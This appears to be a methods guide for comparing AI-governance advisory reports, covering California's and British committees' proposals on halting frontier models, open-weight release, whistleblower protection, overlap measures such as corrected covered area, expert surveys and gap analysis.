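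Most of the Californian column comes from UA.News, which also reports that the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown order and update its safety guidance. The scope comes from *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The article also describes containment plans that developers would draw up with cloud providers and that independent organisations would test regularly.

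The summaries differ on one part of the trigger, so the coder needs the report's own wording. CalMatters writes that the state could step in when companies refuse to contain a system, while Al Bayan also includes companies that are unable to. Only the second version would cover a developer that is trying and failing to regain control of a model. UA.News doesn't mention the developer's conduct.

The two proposals differ most in timing. A British regulator could pause training because it was high-risk, before anything had gone wrong, while California's emergency order would require an imminent threat or a serious risk of losing control. The proposals are compatible if California's report gives these as some of the grounds for halting a model, since one government could adopt both powers and use whichever applied. They contradict each other if the report means that these are the only grounds,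 because the state could then not pause training just for being high-risk.

The first reading is more likely, because the conditions apply to one emergency power and the same report would also let the state set binding standards and limit the use of AI to develop AI. The proposals therefore intersect and do not contradict each other. A government could write California's limits and appeal process into the law that created a British-style regulator.

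Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these would let an official halt a model against the company's wishes. But the accord doesn't contradict the British or Californian proposals, since companies can keep a voluntary promise and also obey a law.

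The difference appears when a company and a government disagree about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic representatives told the British business committee how they would respond to a warning from the security services or the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's representative said that it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger. That promise leaves the company to decide what is convincing, whereas under California's proposal officials would decide and the company could go to court.

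Both representatives added that they do not fully control models running on other companies' infrastructure. If the law applies only to the developer, this lack of control limits a legal power as well as a promise. According to Al Bayan, California's report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. The coder should therefore check whether each proposal covers hosting companies as well as developers.

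### One British regulator or two

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also calls for an AI regulator. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, described it as a "single AI regulator" in LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. Both committees are advising the same government, so any conflict between their recommendations would matter in practice.

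"Single" and "separate" do not conflict, because "single" is about how many AI regulators Britain should have and "separate" is about whether the regulator should be part of the institute. Neither committee regards the institute as a regulator. The business committee states that it is not one, and the human rights committee said that the institute has no statutory power, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

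The recommendations do not conflict on this point, because the coder can describe an arrangement that satisfies both. Parliament creates a single regulator for AI across all sectors, with the power to require independent checks, pause risky training, test systems before they reach the market and withdraw dangerous ones. The institute stays outside the regulator and provides technical evidence.

Three details could change that verdict:

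- **The institute's future.** The human rights committee discusses the institute under its own heading on pages 73 and 74. If the committee recommends there that the regulator absorb the institute, the two reports conflict directly.
- **The scope of the regulator.** The human rights committee wants a body that covers all uses of AI. If the business committee's regulator is meant to cover only high-risk systems and nothing else, Parliament would need two bodies, and neither would be the single regulator.
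- **Who decides what is acceptable.** The business committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept and the regulator to enforce their decisions. Sobel said that the regulator should "set policy".

The last of these is the most likely to be a real conflict, although it may only be a matter of wording. ITPro reports that the human rights committee's regulator would set codes of practice, which it could do within limits chosen by ministers. The committee also wants the AI Bill itself to prohibit some uses, with a public consultation on the details. The coder should rely on the report, since a chair's comment to the press is not a recommendation. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026), the report ends with 59 numbered items, 20 of them recommendations and 39 conclusions. Only the recommendations can contradict those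 of another committee.

The human rights committee recommends prohibiting the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm. This goes much further than anything in the available summaries of the business committee's report. The business committee would let a regulator prohibit deployment case by case. The two recommendations are still compatible, because Parliament could ban some systems outright and let the regulator decide on the rest.

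### Openly released model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. The business committee lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as one of its ten gaps and notes that Chinese developers in particular are publishing more open-weight models.

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, supports open models, arguing that start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier and that organisations with sensitive data can run them themselves. It says that the decision whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models. Because the plan is a government's own policy rather than an advisory report, the coder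 stores it as a comparison and classes any conflict with the British advice as transposed.

Supporting open models can be compatible with wanting safeguards for them, depending on what the safeguards are. The business committee discusses these safeguards from page 18.

| Possible safeguard | Does it conflict with the American plan? |
|---|---|
| The developer tests a model and publishes the results before releasing its weights | No; the developer still decides |
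| The developer waits until a regulator has reviewed the evidence | Probably, for as long as the delay lasts |
| A regulator must approve the release of high-risk models | Yes, for those models |
| The law prohibits open release above a risk threshold | Yes, above the threshold |

SCL describes the British regulator's power to delay or prohibit deployment. If publishing weights counts as deployment, using that power against an open model conflicts with the plan. According to Rijo, the human rights committee wants approval to be required before anyone provides or deploys a system that poses a high risk to human rights. This conflicts with the plan more clearly, because a government could not require that approval and also leave the decision to the developer.

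The British and American positions therefore conflict directly, but only on high-risk models. A government could follow both for a small open model that poses little risk. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, makes a similar distinction. It proposes tiers of openness, with open release only when there is credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. This proposal still conflicts with the American plan when a model lacks such evidence.

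The contradiction test also misses a practical problem. Britain can pass a law on irreversible release whatever the United States does, but the law may achieve little if an American or Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, because people in Britain can download them. The coder should record this relation as "undermines". The problem helps explain why the business committee wants cooperation on high-risk releases among the objectives for Britain's G20 presidency.

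### Where a conflict comes from

After finding a conflict, the coder should work out why the two bodies disagree, because the reason affects what could resolve the conflict.

| Source | Question to ask | What might resolve the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Would they agree if they had the same evidence? | Research, or newer evidence |
| Value | Would they still disagree if they accepted the same facts? | A political decision |
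| Mandate | Did someone ask them different questions? | Reading each recommendation within its remit |
| Legal setting | Would the same body give different advice under another country's law? | Adapting the recommendation |

Much of the difference over halting powers comes from the reports' mandates and legal settings. Newsom asked for advice on a "kill switch" in his September order, according to Random Lengths News, so California's report understandably concentrates on emergencies. The state also had laws on incident reporting and independent verification to build on. Britain has no law on frontier AI, and its committee proposed a regulator with broad powers.

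California's history also shows that a proposal can change while its label stays the same. The "kill switch" in Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The 2026 report adds a power for the state to order a shutdown, so Newsom's veto of the bill is not evidence that he opposed that power.

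The dispute over open weights is partly about values. Someone could accept that a release is irreversible and still think competition and independence from large suppliers are worth the risk. The dispute may also be partly about facts, because the American plan was written before the AI agent incidents of 2026.

Often the sources don't show whether a disagreement is about facts or values. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI needed four guardrails: human control, transparency, independent oversight and keeping the technology from "bad actors". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts this with Trump's statement in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The two may weigh safety against the race with China differently. They may also disagree about the facts, because Burnham was relying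 on the AI Security Institute's view that capabilities could outpace human control, which Trump may not believe. The coder should enter "fact or value, unclear" instead of guessing.

### Recording a conflict without averaging it

Contradictory recommendations should never share a cluster, because no summary statement could represent both. They need a separate entry that links the two records, such as this one:

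| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position A | A high-risk AI system needs approval before anyone provides or deploys it (Joint Committee on Human Rights) |
| Position B | The developer decides whether to release a model openly (US AI Action Plan) |
| Kind | Direct |
| Addressees | Different governments, so transposed |
| Circumstances | Open-weight models that pose a high risk to human rights |
| Likely source | Value, and possibly fact |
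| Would change the verdict | An exemption for open models in the committee's text |
| Resolution | None |

Summarising such a pair as "bodies favour moderate controls on open models" misreports both, since neither recommended that. Support and opposition also need separate counts, because averaging them can make disagreement look like silence. If a synthesist gives +1 to support for prior approval and −1 to opposition, five supporters and five opponents average 0, and so do ten bodies that never mentioned the subject.

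The resolution field should stay empty until someone with authority makes a choice. According to Ludlam and colleagues, the British government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November 2026. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed without any commitments, so it is still undecided who sets the limits on risk. If ministers later accept one committee's answer, the coder adds the decision and its date but keeps the rejected position in the entry.

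### What automatic detection can catch

Computer scientists usually treat contradiction detection as part of *natural language inference*, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) defines a contradiction as two sentences that are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. This definition doesn't quite work for recommendations, because they are not true or false. If one committee recommended a new regulator and another advised against it, the reports of what each committee said can both be true even though the recommendations conflict. A prompt for a language model should therefore ask whether a government could carry out both recommendations.

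Programs can also learn to rely on superficial clues. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, and it still chose the right label for about 67% of one standard dataset. One reason was that words such as "nobody" and "never" were much more common in the contradictions. Current language models are far more capable, but a synthesist should still test them on contradictions without negative words and on compatible pairs that contain "not".

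| Pair or group | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Developers should, or should not, have to report near misses | Caught, because the wording shows the conflict |
| Deadlines of 48 hours and 15 days | Possible false alarm, because the numbers differ |
| Prior approval, and release decided by the developer | Caught if a model reads the pair, but a similarity search may not select it |
| A "single" regulator and a "separate" one | Uncertain, because the answer depends on other pages of the reports |
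| A new regulator and more money for existing ones | Probably missed, because neither text mentions a shared budget |
| Three proposals that exceed a budget together | Missed by any program that compares only pairs |

Selecting pairs by their object field as well as their similarity score would help with the third row, since both recommendations there are about releasing models. For the last two rows, checking every group of three records is impractical, because 200 records form 1,313,400 such groups. It is easier to list the records that depend on the same budget, staff or parliamentary session and have a person read each list as a whole.

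When asking a model whether two recommendations contradict each other, the synthesist can also ask it to describe an arrangement that would satisfy both. A reviewer can then check that arrangement against the two source passages. If it satisfies both, the recommendations do not contradict each other. If the model cannot find an arrangement, a person still has to look for one, because the model may have missed it.

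## Counting agreement without counting one source twice

Once the clusters are settled and conflicts have their own entries, the synthesist can count how many advisory bodies support each measure. People use this count to argue that a measure is a good idea, which is reasonable only if the bodies reached their views more or less independently.

### A table of reports and measures

The UK committee's ten gaps make good starting rows because they already divide the subject and cover more of it than the other bodies' summaries do. The synthesist adds a row whenever another report contains a recommendation that fits none of the ten. Each report family gets one column. The UN panel has no column because it announced no recommendations.

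The cells use four marks:

- **Recommended:** at least one recommendation record in the family matches the row.
- **Mentioned:** the text discusses the measure without asking an identifiable actor to carry it out.
- **Opposed:** the body advises against the measure.
- **Absent:** a coder has read every document in the family and found nothing.

An "absent" entry takes the most work to justify. The table below has none because it is based on the UK committee's summary, the abstract of the European statement, and published accounts of the other two reports. Where those texts are not enough to fill in a cell, it is marked "not checked".

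| Measure | UK committee | California | Australian committee | EU advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | Recommended | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Access to models for outside evaluators or agencies | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Not checked |
| Independent verification | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Mentioned |
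| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Recommended | Recommended | Not checked | Not checked |
| Safety evidence before release | Recommended | Recommended | Not checked | Mentioned |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Mentioned |
| Power to halt a system | Recommended | Recommended | Not checked | Not checked |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Recommended | Not checked | Not checked | Mentioned |
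| Liability and redress | Recommended | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Recommended | Recommended | Not checked | Not checked |
| Limits on using AI to develop AI | Not checked | Recommended | Not checked | Not checked |
| Limits on how regulators use reported information | Not checked | Not checked | Recommended | Not checked |
| More public capacity to evaluate AI | Mentioned | Not checked | Recommended | Recommended |

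The UK column is full for the first ten rows because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it makes recommendations on every gap. The committee also says the UK "will need to retain, resource and constantly refresh" its frontier capabilities. This counts only as a mention for now, though the committee's final list may contain a firmer version.

The European abstract needed the most judgement. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's page lists independent evaluations and incident reporting as parts of a safety "ecosystem" that must keep evolving, but does not say who should set them up. By contrast, the advisers say Europe must expand its own capacity to evaluate AI systems, which is specific enough to count because they are advising the European Commission. They also call for effective enforcement of the EU AI Act, so they may have seen no need to recommend things the Act already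 requires. A cell marked "absent" should therefore have a note if the measure is already law.

California's first cell is "not checked" even though the California governor's release proposes that the state set baseline safety standards. A standard can specify what developers should test without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

The choice of columns also affects the count. Adding the Joint Committee on Human Rights as a fifth column would give the rows on safety evidence and halting powers another supporter each, because of the regulator the committee proposes. It might also give liability a second supporter. The committee objects that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and it says responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

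### The whistleblower row

The UK and Californian cells for whistleblowers are both marked "recommended", but the two bodies recommend different things. The British committee wants the government to introduce protected channels for whistleblowers, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The Californian panel wants to extend existing protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports.

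California's proposal only makes sense alongside current state law. SB 53 protects "covered employees". Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, explains that this means employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors, and staff whose work does not directly address that risk. Adding contractors would close part of the gap, but it might not help an engineer on an unrelated team who notices something alarming. The coder would also have to check whether an external auditor counts as a contractor, which matters because the state plans to rely heavily on auditors.

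The idea of covering contractors also predates the 2026 report. PYMNTS's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Report on Foundation Model Regulation* (2025) describes a March 2025 draft that considered safeguards for contractors as well as employees. The draft also advised protecting people who report that a company broke its own safety policies, even if it broke no law. Whether the 2026 panel took up that second idea has not been checked.

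The British proposal has a different origin. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs on 13 October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law adds that former employees described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from speaking up. A protected channel alone would not remove these. Someone who could lose money for criticising a former employer needs the law to override the contract, so the coder should check whether the committee discusses such an override on page 21.

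Under the two-way test the proposals are intersecting, because a protected channel open to contractors and former employees would carry out part of both. Both would also satisfy this summary: "The law should give people who raise safety concerns about frontier AI more protection than they have now." The entry for the row would then read:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Support | At least two of four families |
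| Variant on channels | Protected channels (UK) |
| Variant on coverage | Contractors and former employees (California) |
| Contracts that restrict disclosure | Described by UK witnesses; remedy not checked |
| Earlier version | California's March 2025 draft |
| Still to read | Australian final report and European statement |

"At least two" is the right wording until someone has searched the other reports. "Only two" would turn unread pages into evidence.

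### Measuring overlap across the whole table

Medical researchers who review other people's reviews use a similar table, with clinical studies as rows and reviews as columns. If several reviews include the same study, combining their results counts its patients more than once. In 2014 Pieper and colleagues proposed the *corrected covered area* to measure this overlap:

CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

Here N is the number of filled cells, r the number of rows and c the number of columns. A row is in the table only if it has at least one filled cell, so the formula subtracts r from both the numerator and the denominator. The result is 0 if every row has exactly one filled cell and 1 if every cell is filled.

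If we count only "recommended" cells, the table has N = 24, r = 13 and c = 4. The corrected covered area is (24 − 13)/(52 − 13), or 11/39, about 28%, but small choices change this figure a lot.

| Version of the table | N | r | c | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended cells only | 24 | 13 | 4 | 28% |
| Mentioned cells count too | 29 | 13 | 4 | 41% |
| The UK committee's ten rows only | 20 | 10 | 4 | 33% |
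| Extra rows for a 48-hour deadline and for near misses | 26 | 15 | 4 | 24% |
| The UN panel as an empty fifth column | 24 | 13 | 5 | 21% |
| Every unchecked cell turns out to be recommended | 47 | 13 | 4 | 87% |

The outcome in the last row is unlikely, but it shows that 28% is only a minimum while 23 of the 52 cells are unchecked.

Pieper and colleagues suggested that a value up to 5% is slight overlap, 6–10% moderate, 11–15% high and anything above that very high. All six versions would be "very high", so the scale is not useful here. In medicine, a row is a single published study that a review either includes or does not. In this comparison, the synthesist decides how broad a row is, and many reports can easily match a broad row. Starting from one committee's list also guarantees that the committee's own column is nearly full.

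The cut-offs also treat overlap as a problem, because in medicine it means the same data appear twice. Two committees that recommend incident reporting may have copied one source or reached the same conclusion from different evidence, and the table looks the same either way. It is better to publish the figure with the table and leave out the labels.

### Looking for shared sources

To find out which case applies, the synthesist has to look at how the reports came about. Four kinds of link are worth recording.

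**Members and advisers.** The governor's release on the 2026 California report names four experts, including Gillian Hadfield. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also lists her among the reviewers of its March 2025 draft. The two reports came from separate inquiries, so they are different families, but her involvement in both makes them less than fully independent. The same list includes Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, so a committee that relied on that report would have a more distant link to the California work.

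At the British hearing on 13 October, MPs put the former employees' evidence to four AI companies, some of which also gave evidence to other inquiries.

**Cited documents.** Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the 2026 California report cites a body called Guidelight AI Standards with approval. If another committee's proposed standards drew on the same body, the two reports would share a source even if neither committee had read the other's report. Wiblin also notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. The Australian committee wants much the same thing, and its footnotes may show whether it took the idea from the chief executives, another witness or neither.

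A program can search two reports for identical runs of, say, eight words, ignoring the titles of laws and quotations from the same witness. A match suggests copying, but the search will miss ideas that a committee borrowed and rewrote.

The corrected covered area is more informative here than it was for measures, because its rows can again be sources. For example, five companies have already been identified as witnesses across three inquiries: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the British business inquiry, Meta and Microsoft in the human rights inquiry, and OpenAI in Australia. That gives seven filled cells in five rows and three columns, so the overlap is (7 − 5)/(15 − 5), or 20%. Complete witness lists, which should also include academics and campaigners, would give a different figure.

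The synthesist can then record the links for each pair of reports.

| Pair | Members and advisers | Witnesses | Documents and wording | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California 2025 and California 2026 | Hadfield | Not checked | Both would protect contractors | High |
| UK business and human rights committees | Not checked | Meta | Not checked | Medium |
| UK business and Australian committees | None; different parliaments | OpenAI | Not checked | Low to medium |
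| UK business committee and California 2026 | No shared names | Not checked | Not checked | Low, provisionally |

The last column records a judgement, which a second coder should also make separately. A shared witness is weaker evidence of dependence than a shared adviser, because the witness does not help write the recommendations.

### The effective number of sources

The *effective number of sources* turns such judgements into a discount. For n sources with the same correlation ρ between each pair, it is:

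n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging measurements. If n independent measurements each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair instead has correlation ρ, the average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is how many independent measurements would give an equally precise average. Five reports with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7.

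| Correlation ρ | 3 reports | 5 reports | 20 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

As the number of reports n grows, the effective number of independent reports approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reports count as fewer than two, so one independent source adds more than ten similar ones.

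Some pairs of reports are more closely related than others, so the synthesist can use the average correlation across all pairs. This gives the same answer as the full calculation when every report has equal weight. Suppose the two Californian reports and the British one all support protecting whistleblowers. If the assumed correlation is 0.8 between the Californian reports and 0.1 between each of them and the British one, the average is about 0.33 and the effective number is 1.8. Counting all the Californian work as one source would have given 2, so in this case the simple rule gives nearly the same answer.

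The parameter ρ should measure how correlated the bodies' *errors* are, since two careful committees that are both right will agree even if they are independent. Estimating it is hard because it would take a long list of past recommendations and a reliable record of which ones worked, and AI governance has no such record. Correlating the columns of the table would not help, because the UK column is filled in for every row taken from the UK report.

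So ρ has to be assumed for now, and the synthesist should state that assumption and try several values. If a conclusion holds at both 0.1 and 0.5, the exact value does not matter much. A report that gives "1.7 effective sources" should also give the assumed correlation, so that readers don't mistake a guess for a measurement.

### Whether repetition is evidence of merit

Suppose advisory bodies recommend 70% of the measures that would work and 40% of those that would not. Each independent recommendation multiplies the odds that a measure works by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Someone who starts at even odds would be 64% confident after one recommendation and 84% confident after three independent ones. If the second and third bodies copied the first, confidence should stay at 64%. The percentages are invented, and real committees may be better or worse judges. The calculation also leaves out bodies that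 considered the measure and decided against it, which should lower confidence.

There is a reasonable case for counting agreement even when the sources are partly dependent, because a committee that hears a proposal from someone else can still reject it. The British MPs put the serious allegations they heard to the companies the same day, which is a better test than repeating them from a newspaper. Agreement between bodies with different remits is also informative. For example, the two British committees both wanted someone to have the power to remove dangerous systems, so a minister can fairly conclude that the idea is not eccentric.

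One objection is that the real figures are unknown and might be much closer together than 70% and 40%. If committees recommend good and bad measures equally often, even a hundred recommendations are no evidence that a measure is good. Committees do not pay for what they propose, and few stay to see whether it worked. They are also likely to prefer measures that are familiar and easy to explain. Independent evaluation has support from governments and from some of the companies that would be evaluated. Anthropic told CalMatters that it was encouraged by the California report's work on the subject. This support may mean that evaluation is obviously sensible, or that developers object to it less than to other safeguards.

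Counting supporters also puts new ideas at a disadvantage. California's proposed limit on using AI to develop AI has one supporter in the table. According to Wiblin, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. He considers this the most important part of the plan. He also points out that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report. Becerra did mention the power to shut models down, the reporting of incidents, verification by outsiders, and standards. Standards has no row of its own in the table, and the other three each have at least two supporters. If legislators use counts to decide what to keep, they may drop the cap because other committees had not considered it yet.

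A count of agreeing reports is decent evidence that advisers find a measure acceptable, and a practical way to choose which proposals to examine first. It seems to be weak evidence that the measure works, and one report backed by a good trial should outweigh several without one.

### Asking experts directly

Surveys avoid some of these problems because every respondent sees the same list. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most tasks. Of those experts, 98% agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment and commission third-party audits of their models.

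In a newer survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. The team had started with a literature review and refined a list of 37 measures after a workshop. They also collected the experts' reasons, which Schuett's survey had not done.

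| Measure in the survey | Agreement across the four risks | Nearest row in the table | Families recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Mandatory incident reporting | At least 3 |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% | Independent verification | At least 3 |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | Safety evidence before release | At least 2 |
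| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | Protection for whistleblowers | At least 2 |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 51–78% | Define unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | At least 1 |

The two sets of results agree in direction, which is mildly reassuring, but the measures do not match exactly. In the survey, a third party sets the risk thresholds and crossing one triggers an immediate halt, whereas the British committee wants ministers to decide what is acceptable. The survey's incident reporting means disclosure to "relevant stakeholders", which need not include a government. The differences between measures are also small for a sample of this size. Even if all 76 experts answered a question, a 70% result would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

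The surveys measure several things that a count of reports cannot. A committee that never mentions whistleblowers might oppose protecting them, take the protection for granted or have run out of time, whereas a survey respondent can disagree or answer "I don't know". Support for filtering a model's inputs and outputs ranged from 51% to 84% depending on the risk, a variation that a single "recommended" mark would hide. Respondents could also say that a measure was not technically feasible, but at least 91% thought each measure was feasible.

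Uuk and colleagues' questionnaire asked experts to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. It therefore left out most of what a parliamentary committee spends its time on, such as drafting the law, finding the money and agreeing on a text with colleagues from other parties. Only 7.9% of the sample came from industry, and the team acknowledges possible response bias.

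A survey may not be a separate source either. Uuk and colleagues took some of their measures from Schuett's survey and a 2023 British government paper, and experts who answer surveys may also advise committees. The synthesist should therefore check the list of respondents, if there is one, against the committees' lists of members and witnesses.

Both surveys also predate the AI agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed what experts think about containment and shutdown powers. A short new survey could use the table's 13 rows as its questions and let respondents oppose a measure or say that they had not considered it. It would be particularly useful for rows with one supporter, such as the cap on AI research by AI, because a measure may have little support either because it is a bad idea or because it is new.

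## Finding what the reports leave out

A table that counts support for each recommended measure omits any measure that no body recommended. To find these omissions, the synthesist needs a reference list of risks, actors or actions that the reports could have covered. The synthesist should publish this list with the results, since a different list can show different gaps in the same reports.

### Choosing a reference list

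| Reference list | Gaps it can reveal | Gaps it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Risks that no report addresses | Missing actions, and new risks inside a broad category |
| Expert ratings | Neglected risks that experts consider serious | Risks that the survey left out |
| Recorded incidents | Failures that have already happened and could happen again | Harms that have not happened yet |
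| All the reports combined | Measures that one body recommended and others did not | Anything that every body missed |

The choice of risk list affects which omissions a coder finds. For example, California's proposed limit on using AI to develop AI addresses a risk that has no separate category in the MIT risk taxonomy. The taxonomy lists AI development as one of several abilities under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", alongside deception and weapons development. A coder using this list would count a report that discussed only weapons as covering the category, and would miss that the report leaves out AI development. Comparing the reports with each other reveals the omission immediately.

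The combined list is the best starting point for finding actions that an advisory report leaves out, and a taxonomy is best for finding missing risks. Expert ratings can then help reviewers decide which gaps to look at first.

An apparent gap can also come from the choice of documents. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, looked for overlaps and gaps in AI laws, directives and standards from city to international level. They left out material they considered too technical or academic, which was reasonable because they were writing for policymakers. But a safeguard described only in technical documents would look like a gap in their review even if engineers used it every day.

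### Why a report may leave something out

| Reason | Evidence to look for | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the mandate | Terms of reference or a statement of scope | Look for a body whose mandate includes the topic |
| Already covered by law | A statute that applies to the same actors | Check whether the law is enough |
| Considered and rejected | Minutes, draft amendments, published evidence | Record the objection |
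| Overlooked | No sign of the other three | Raise the topic with the body or a later inquiry |

A report may leave out a topic for more than one reason. The 2026 California report covers only catastrophic risk, so it leaves out automated discrimination, job loss and children's safety, according to CalMatters. Its coauthors argue that licensed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to test for other harms later. Newsom had also signed dozens of AI bills two months earlier, in September, including some that protect children and workers. Someone who recorded only the report's narrow scope might wrongly conclude that California had neglected children.

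A report's stated scope also doesn't excuse every omission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that it does not address every policy question raised by the spread of generative AI. It concentrates on governing frontier models, so its scope would not explain a missing safeguard for those models.

"Considered and rejected" applies when a body dropped a measure without discussing it in the report. If the report argues against the measure, the coder should mark it "opposed" in the support table.

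Committees have no record of what they failed to consider, so labelling an omission "overlooked" is always an inference. It is safer to label it "unexplained" until someone has read the minutes and evidence.

### Comparing US federal documents with expert ratings

Hung and colleagues compared a much larger collection of documents with expert opinion. They used 684 US federal documents from the AGORA archive, covering January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and including both proposals and enacted measures. A language model had already scored each document's coverage of 24 risks and 14 economic sectors.

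The expert ratings came from a separate MIT survey of 272 people in late 2025, which used the *Delphi method*. In this method, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds so that nobody's reputation dominates. Over three rounds, the experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and at least 60% matched it exactly.

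Hung and colleagues measured coverage in two ways. *Breadth* is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk or sector. *Depth* is the share of the documents mentioning it that also describe explicit governance measures, the top level of the three-point coverage scale. Nine documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, so the breadth is 9/684, or 1.3%. Only one of the nine describes explicit governance measures, so the depth is 1/9, or 11%.

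| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0% |
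| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

No risk had a depth above 50%, so most documents that raised a risk gave it a few sentences at most. Depth figures based on only a few documents are unstable, though. One additional document that covered multi-agent risks in detail would raise the depth for that risk from 11% to 20%.

Across the whole archive of about 1,000 documents, MIT also found the least coverage of AI welfare, multi-agent risks and economic devaluation. This adds little independent support, because most of the federal documents are in both analyses and the same model scored them. Governance failure ranked near the top in both, and 267 of the federal documents mentioned it. MIT warns that the model tends to credit documents with too much coverage when they contain governance-related language, so this result may be inflated.

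### The attention divergence formula

To compare sectors, Hung and colleagues calculated an *attention divergence* for every combination of risk and sector:

Attention divergence = (v − 1)/4 − s

Here v is the experts' vulnerability rating, which the first part of the formula converts from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale. The *sector share*, s, is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. A positive result means the converted rating is higher than the sector share.

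For example, the experts gave the finance sector a median rating of 5 for fraud, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. The divergence is (5 − 1)/4 − 0.20 = 0.80.

Finance had the largest overall divergence of the 14 sectors. Its median rating was 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention it. Public administration had one of the smallest divergences. Its median rating was above 4 for only three risks, and 392 documents mention it.

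A sector's overall score is the root mean square of its 24 divergences, which is the square root of the average of their squares. This gives extra weight to large divergences. Two divergences of 0.4 have a root mean square of 0.4, while 0.8 and 0 have one of about 0.57, although both pairs average 0.4. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so a sector with more attention than its rating suggests could get the same score as one with less. Anyone using the overall score should also check the individual divergences.

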